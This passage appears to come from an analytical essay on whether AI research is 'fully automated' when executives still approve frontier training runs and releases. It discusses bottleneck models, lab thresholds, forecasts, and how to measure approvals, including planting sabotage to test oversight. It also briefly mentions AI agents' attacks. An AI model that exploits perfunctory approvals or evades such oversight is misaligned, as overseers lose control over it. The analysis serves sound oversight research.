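A lab's progress also depends on computing. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which

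research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

With no extra computing, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research 1.77 times, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its pace. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calculates a slightly smaller effect, with an uplift of four speeding up AI progress 1.75 times. Greenblatt guesses that the actual uplift at the time was only about 1.55.

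Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. If AI doubles the pace of overall progress while computing power for training grows at its usual rate, software must be improving roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so their work has to speed up by about the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, but people have overestimated this before.

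If Cotra is right, researchers' work has sped up about tenfold but the lab's progress has only doubled. Under Amdahl's law, the part that didn't get faster would have to take 80 of the original 180 days. Approvals are very unlikely to take that long. Experiments and training runs that wait for chips are a much better explanation, so a lab in this position would gain more from extra chips than from fewer sign-offs.

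Chips may also explain more of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. Counting that growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing, which isn't the same as computing for experiments, so both could be right. The cause of the acceleration matters for forecasts because a lab can't increase its spending on chips as quickly as it can start more agents.

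### What the last human task is worth

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general account of bottlenecks. In his model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how well they perform them, and how much a weak task holds back the others. Amdahl's law is the case where overall output is a harmonic average of the tasks, which slow tasks pull down sharply. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields that put the typical field close to that case, but they are based on differences between human teams, not on research done by AI.

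Jones's model is nevertheless less restrictive than the 180-day example, because a lab can move its money. When AI makes some tasks almost free, the lab can spend what it saves on those that remain. In the harmonic case, if AI becomes infinitely good at everything else,

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the original spending on the remaining tasks)²

If the remaining human work originally took one eighteenth of the spending, the limit is 324 times rather than 18. A lab would reach it only if it put 18 times as many people on that work and they finished it 18 times as fast. Adding people could speed up reading code or questioning a team about its recipe, but it would help much less with the final decision, because a company has one chief executive and adding people to a meeting rarely shortens it.

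The model also suggests that sign-offs would be a fairly small obstacle to rapid progress. If people account for two-thirds of research spending at the start, AI could accelerate research tenfold by taking over a little more than half of their tasks, provided it is good enough at them. If AI takes over 90%, the limit rises to 225 times. Jones expects the effects to be largest in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and smaller in fields that rely heavily on experiments, with AI research somewhere in between.

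The quality of a human task matters as well as the delay it causes. Gans and Goldfarb examine this in *O-Ring Automation* (January 2026), which is named after a model by the economist Michael Kremer. The O-ring was the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the product.

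Suppose a project worth $1 billion has ten tasks, each done at 90% quality, so the result is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the full amount. Improving one task to 95% adds about $19 million. If machines then do the other nine tasks at 99%, the same improvement to the last human task adds about $46 million, more than twice as much. The person can also spend all their time on that task, so they will probably do it better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, and that automating one task changes the return to automating the others.

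Their argument applies better to a person who chooses between research directions than to one who checks for mistakes. A good choice is worth more when the rest of the lab carries it out well, but a check is worth less as the AI makes fewer mistakes, unless the stakes grow at least as fast as the error rate falls. For example, if the error rate halves while the stakes double, the check keeps its value.

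Jones adds that labs will create verification tasks where research is sensitive to mistakes, and that fewer of these tasks would need people if AI could verify its own work. It remains unclear, even with both models, whether labs will trust AI to do this.

### Pressure to shorten approvals and reasons to keep them

Competition makes delay look worse than its financial cost alone would. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, suggests that intense industrial competition was probably the biggest driver of that year's progress. Suppose two labs are identical except that one has a 180-day cycle that includes ten days of approvals, and the other skips the approvals. The faster lab needs more than eight years to get one model ahead. If everything else becomes ten times as fast but approvals still take ten days, it needs about 46 days.

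Some evidence suggests that pressure from rivals weakens commitments of this kind. In February, Anthropic cited less careful developers when it narrowed its promise to pause, but it kept its sign-offs for releases. No public record shows a leading lab abolishing human approval of releases to save time.

Reviewers who rarely object are also easy to cut. Suppose AI gets one frontier launch in 100 wrong and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. At three launches a year, they would make a justified objection about once every 67 years. This review was worth keeping in the earlier cost example, but executives who see only approvals for decades may reasonably doubt that. We can only guess how they would respond, because no lab has had both fast AI and uneventful approvals for long enough.

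Governments can make skipping a review worse for a lab than doing it. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the company lost 19 days, nearly twice the total approval time in the example. California can also fine labs, and the European Commission can recall a model. A company sued over a harmful release would presumably also want to show that a qualified person had examined the risks. But the laws mostly let the lab decide how long and thorough a review is.

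Owners have their own reason to keep people in charge of large sums. Companies commonly require approval for big purchases, even when they trust the manager asking, because the person accountable for the money wants to control it. That reason would still apply if AI made better decisions than any executive. But it only supports human control of the budget, and a finance chief can approve a $500 million run without looking at the training recipe.

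Distrust of the models is the strongest reason to keep a thorough review, and it may grow as research speeds up. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Crossing the threshold can bring in outside reviewers, so faster research there can add checks just when each day of waiting delays more work. OpenAI accepted long delays after its agents' attacks in July, which suggests that a serious incident can outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks.

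A lab that wants both speed and a human decision may keep the sign-off and shorten the review. If approval took one hour of a 180-day cycle, the cycle could still speed up more than 4,000 times, so the signature itself need not slow the lab much. Review takes time because reviewers read, test and ask questions, which is also how they catch mistakes. They could start weeks earlier and follow a recipe as it develops, leaving only the latest changes to check when the cluster becomes free. This would take more of their working time but delay the lab by fewer days.

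## Is research fully automated if a person still approves the largest decisions?

A lab could have agents choose the research questions, run the experiments, write the training recipe and draft the release plan, while people only approve or refuse each frontier run and each release. Most published definitions of automated AI research could include this lab, because they describe what AI can do rather than which decisions people keep.

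### What the definitions require

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Because the definition is about capability, a lab could have such a system and still require it to wait for permission. Anthropic's description of that future includes people, although "fully autonomously" seems to exclude them. They would put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI.

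Anthropic also describes a milder future in which AI does much of the development work but people still set research directions and judge results. It thinks this future is more likely on current evidence. By this account, the imagined lab has reached full self-improvement if its executives only check what the agents propose, but not if they choose between research programmes.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" by March 2028. It has already met its goal of building a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction". A person who directs work decides what it should be, while a supervisor may only watch and step in when something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as able to set its own research questions, which fits this change. The imagined lab could therefore meet OpenAI's goal. OpenAI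 treats "full" recursive self-improvement as further off and doesn't yet know how to reach it safely, but it doesn't define how much people would still do.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases two of its milestones on whether a company would rather do without humans or without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a similar milestone for research, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI.

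A company can reach these milestones without firing anyone. The imagined lab could reach both and keep its executives, who are neither software engineers nor researchers. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Such an AI would presumably judge a launch better than any executive, so a lab that still required an executive's approval would need a reason other than the executive's skill.

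Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a more demanding definition in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. In their model, AI fully automates research when it can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking, so the replacements for 1,000 researchers would do about 3,600 person-years of work every day, counting 250 working days a year. An executive could still approve each launch, but would see almost none of the work behind it. Whether this is full automation depends on whether the executive counts as one of the researchers AI has to replace.

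The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence defines research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of technical progress would fall by less than 25%. One could in principle measure this, though the author calls the threshold arbitrary. It is also fairly loose, since a lab's research could count as fully automated while its staff still made progress up to a third faster (1 ÷ 0.75).

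Because this definition relies on a measure of technical progress, it counts the delay from a safety check but not the harm the check prevents. In the earlier example of a 27-day development cycle, dropping ten days of approvals made the lab 59% faster. If technical staff gave those approvals, firing them would speed up progress and make research look more thoroughly automated, even if they had been preventing dangerous releases.

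| Milestone | What has to be true | Can people still approve launches and releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI can design and develop its successor by itself | Yes, if they check the work and don't direct it |
| Automated AI researcher | AI does research under human supervision | Yes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers alone | Yes |
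| Replacement of every researcher | 30 fast AI systems can do each researcher's job | Yes, unless approving a launch is a researcher's job |
| The 25% test | Firing technical staff would slow progress by less than 25% | Yes, unless losing the approvers would slow it more than that |

Epoch AI's scale comes closest to treating human approval as a limit on automation, because a person approves the outputs at level 4 and has little or no involvement at level 5. But the scale rates each task separately, so a lab could score 5 on almost every task and 4 on the decision to launch.

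### Forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Until this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that AI now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

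They then used several methods to forecast the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its work | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their full model that match an acceleration of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

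The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks because most of them rely on METR's report, Anthropic's own figures, or both. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli's analysis put the share below half. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. With a share of 40%, the figure falls to about 1.3. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required their model to match a slower pace in May.

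According to Planned Obsolescence, someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by choosing a different definition. The essay separates three milestones. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can make any progress at all without people, "parity" when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when research would go faster without people.

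The essay predicts adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. A Superhuman AI Researcher should be somewhat harder to reach than parity, because it is compared with the world's best researchers rather than the company's own staff. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless expect it sooner than the essay predicts parity, so the two forecasts differ on the pace of AI progress as well as in terminology.

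None of these dates is a forecast of when people will stop approving frontier runs. A lab might have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but have seen it make only two or three launch decisions, which is far too few to measure how often it is wrong.

### The labs' own thresholds

The labs' safety policies also have thresholds for automated research, based on speed or capability. Chan and colleagues quote an early 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, whose threshold was AI that could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The current version also requires the pace to double, with automation as a plausible cause. A lab can reach either threshold while people still approve every launch.

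Anthropic appears to count research as automated even when people still make the largest decisions. It said in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, although its executives still decide on releases and it estimated that Claude did none of the company's research and development fully autonomously in August.

OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement assumes that human researchers remain. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving each researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

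The "Critical" level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework refers to fully automated AI research, but defines it by either capability or speed. The capability criterion is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The speed criterion is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example of that pace, and those four weeks could include ten days of human approvals. Google DeepMind's capability level for machine-learning research similarly concerns models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

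A threshold based on the pace of research makes sense for a safety policy. A model that can design its successor is dangerous if someone steals it, and it can advance AI faster than safety research can keep up, whether or not an executive approves each run. A lab also can't avoid such a threshold by adding an approval step. The drawback is that research can speed up for other reasons, such as more chips for experiments, so someone has to work out how much of the increase came from AI.

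### Is approving a launch part of research?

One view is that approving a decision is part of owning the lab, not part of doing the research. A foundation that refuses to fund a medical trial has not done medical research, and neither has a regulator that refuses to approve a drug. By the same reasoning, the executives of the imagined lab provide money and permission, and AI does all the research. If any human approval ruled out full automation, no company could fully automate anything, since its owners can always stop paying for the work.

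The opposing view is that choosing what to scale is part of research, perhaps the most important part. Descriptions of AI research support this. Epoch AI's list of research tasks begins with a group called Decide, which OpenAI summarizes as what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. Chan and colleagues include prioritising ideas in AI research, and Anthropic includes deciding which experiments to run. Anthropic's most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. If choosing between two $200 ablations is research, then choosing between two $500 million recipes seems to be research too.

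Chan and colleagues give a further reason to count such decisions. AI could take over nearly every research task while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still held back progress. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically but barely change most measures of automation. If a definition ignored that activity, research would count as fully automated just before the largest speedup.

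Anthropic doubts that human direction is so decisive. It points out that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, AI could drive a lot of progress without being very good at choosing research problems. But this argument is about how much human direction contributes, and even a small contribution is part of the research.

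The two views fit different approvers. An executive who refuses a run because the company needs the chips for its customers is acting as an owner, while a chief scientist who refuses it because the gains came from experiments at a single model size is doing research, even though the approval step is the same. This suggests a third view, that the answer depends on whether the approver adds information to the technical decision. Planned Obsolescence gives the example of a chess player who defers to a computer teammate on every move. The player contributes nothing, although the team can draw against another computer.

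A fairer test of full automation is whether a competent approver with enough time and access to the evidence would improve the lab's decisions, rather than whether its current executives do. If only the current executives counted, a lab could make its research "fully automated" by having them stop reading the evidence. They would stop adding information, although the AI would be no better than before. If a competent approver would improve the decisions, the lab has stopped using human judgement before AI could replace it.

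With that correction, the third view seems the most useful, because a lab can test it. It can measure:

1. how often approval changes what happens
2. whether results get worse without approval
3. how much expert time approval takes.

### A hundred requests and three refusals

Suppose a lab's agents make 100 requests in a year, nearly all for intermediate runs that cost $2 million each, and the approver refuses three. The low refusal rate does not by itself show that the approval is a formality.

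In the notation of the review threshold, p is the AI's error rate, d is the reviewer's chance of catching a mistake, and f is the chance of blocking a good proposal. The share of requests that the approver refuses is

refusal rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Many combinations of p, d and f give 3%. The table shows three of them.

| | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
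|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, excellent approver | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, weak approver | 30 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| Excellent AI, mistaken approver | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The approver catches every mistake in the first row, misses 27 in the second and does only harm in the third. With only three refusals in 100 requests, luck also matters, and the long-run refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

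Counting refusals also misses much of what an approver does. If 20 of the 97 approved runs went ahead only after the approver asked for a smaller run or one more test, approval changed 23 decisions, not three. Agents and staff may also drop weak proposals because they expect a refusal, and those never appear in the count. The lab could measure the changes approvers ask for by recording exactly what the AI would do before the approver sees the request, then comparing that with what happens. Dropped proposals are harder to measure, because the lab would have to know what people and agents would have proposed if nobody had been checking.

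A few refusals can justify a year of reviews. At $20,000 each, 100 reviews a year cost $2 million. Refusing three worthless runs that would have cost $2 million each would save $6 million. Refusing one frontier run that would have wasted $500 million would save enough to pay for 250 years of reviews.

The most informative test is whether results get worse without approval, but it is also the hardest to carry out. Chan and colleagues suggest recording defects in AI's work by how much human review it received. But a sensible lab reviews its riskiest work most closely, so reviewed work could contain more defects even if the review helps. The lab can avoid this problem by choosing at random which intermediate runs skip approval.

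Testing whether approval reduces failures would take many runs. If 6% of runs failed without approval and 3% failed with it, the lab would need about 745 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 100 requests a year, that would take 15 years, and the lab would have replaced its AI many times by then.

Running the three refused proposals anyway would be much quicker and would cost $6 million. If 6% of all proposals fail, the chance that three picked at random would all fail is 0.06³, or about 0.02%. Three failures would therefore be strong evidence that the approver could recognize bad proposals. The lab still wouldn't know how many bad proposals the approver had let through, and it couldn't use this method on runs it had refused because they were dangerous.

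The lab could plant faults in some requests to find out what the approver misses. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test, in which an AI is instructed to sabotage research in a controlled environment and the lab measures how often its oversight systems detect the sabotage. If the approver caught 10 of 20 deliberately flawed requests, d would be about 50%, although with so few requests it could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The planted faults would have to resemble the mistakes that AI really makes, which the lab may not know about.

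The last measurement is expert time. If the approver spends five minutes on each request, the year's approvals take about eight hours. If two experts spend 30 hours each on every request, approvals take 6,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. Eight hours may count as "little or no" human involvement in Epoch AI's terms, but 6,000 hours of expert analysis looks like research labour. Time alone doesn't show that the work is useful, since experts can spend 30 hours on the wrong question, but five minutes is too short for anyone to check a training recipe.

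The measurements are most useful together. If approvals take eight hours a year, rarely change a decision and don't affect results, and a careful expert with more time would do no better, the lab has automated its research and people only keep authority over it. If approvals take thousands of hours and the runs get worse without them, people are still doing part of the research. An executive who takes five minutes to cancel a run because money is short also changes the outcome, but that decision has little to do with research.

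### What a lab could record

Two of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose would provide some of the evidence. The first is a survey that staff fill in each time the lab makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, dividing computing between teams or deploying a model. It covers what AI contributed, for example whether it:

- generated the options that people chose from
- analysed data or drafted the decision memo
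- made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes
- raised a concern that changed the decision.

Staff also rate how crucial the AI's part was and describe how they oversaw it. A lab could add the survey to the forms it already uses to approve training runs, so collecting the answers should be fairly easy. It is harder to define which decisions count as high-stakes and how to judge the AI's role in them.

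The survey answers are subjective, and people may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. For example, an executive who adopted an AI's memo in full might describe it as background material. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decision was good. Because the answers reveal how a company makes decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to governments, possibly combined into figures for the whole industry.

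The other measure is a list of the actions AI may take and how much human approval, if any, each one needs. The actions could include changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model and opening sensitive data. A lab that lets its agents do these things has already had to decide on permissions, so it mainly needs to write them down and keep the list current.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the written rules may not match practice, since staff may grant exceptions easily or human approval may be "perfunctory". The list also doesn't reflect how reliable the AI is. The imagined lab's list would look impressive because it would require human approval for every frontier run and release, however little the lab's executives understood.

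The survey can reveal some of these empty approvals. If the list requires a person to approve frontier runs, and the surveys show that people adopted the AI's recommendation unchanged ten times in a row, someone should check whether they added anything, though all ten recommendations may have been good. Asking how many hours each approver spent, which the proposed survey doesn't do, would help to distinguish these cases.

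The lab would collect all this information about itself. Chan and colleagues note that companies may understate automation if they fear government intervention, and that most of their measures detect automation only after it has happened. A legal requirement for human approval would give labs more reason to make approvals look more substantial than they were.

### Rules that depend on human approval

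In 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing to agree on red lines for AI proposed that AI should not improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance." The wording is a useful test because it mentions approval directly, though the statement is not a law.

An executive's signature on each frontier run is clearly explicit approval, but a standing permission for agents to keep retraining themselves probably isn't. It is less clear where self-improvement begins. If the approval requirement applies only when a lab trains a new model, the imagined lab complies. If it also covers ablations that improve the next training recipe, the lab would need to approve thousands of them.

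The statement also requires assistance, which is a stronger condition than approval, because someone who only approves a new system has not helped to design or build it. Read literally, the statement would forbid the imagined lab's research even if a person approved every run. But a lab could have an engineer type the launch command and call that assistance. Without a standard for how much people must understand or contribute, a lab could use a formal sign-off to satisfy the statement's wording while defeating its purpose.

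US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who violate the bans could face up to 20 years in prison.

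The bill would also ban AI with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

Research can count as fully automated even if a person approves the largest decisions, because the test is what the system has the capacity to do. A model could have the capacity to automate the whole process even when a lab keeps a human approval in it, though a lawyer might argue that such a process isn't automated. The lab would also have to show that the model didn't greatly accelerate research, which would be difficult with Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

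Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because its sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A court might read "automate" more narrowly, to mean the whole research process, and Anthropic's August figures suggest AI couldn't yet do all of it. Even then, the phrase "greatly accelerate" could cover the leading models. The bill makes human approval irrelevant, which prevents labs from evading it with a meaningless signature but also gives a lab no credit for excellent review.

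In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and suggested that it might attract Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which Reason says uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Whether human approval mattered would depend on the definition. A lab could violate a ban on AI capable of designing its own successor even if people approved every run, while one signature might be enough to comply with a ban on AI developing a successor without human involvement.

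| Rule | What it restricts | Would a formal sign-off satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | AI improving itself without human approval and assistance | The approval part, but not clearly the assistance part |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Superintelligence, and systems with traits such as the capacity to automate research | No |
| Proposed ban on recursive self-improvement, 2026 | Not yet defined | Only if the ban depends on human involvement and sets no standard for it |

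A legislator who wanted human approval to matter could write a rule requiring the approver to be independent of the team that made the proposal, to have access to the code and logs, and to pass a comprehension audit. The rule could also require the lab to report what the approver changed and how long the review took. Regulators could check these conditions much more easily than they could decide whether the approver was doing research. Chan and colleagues recommend further research on whether and how to impose requirements for human oversight.
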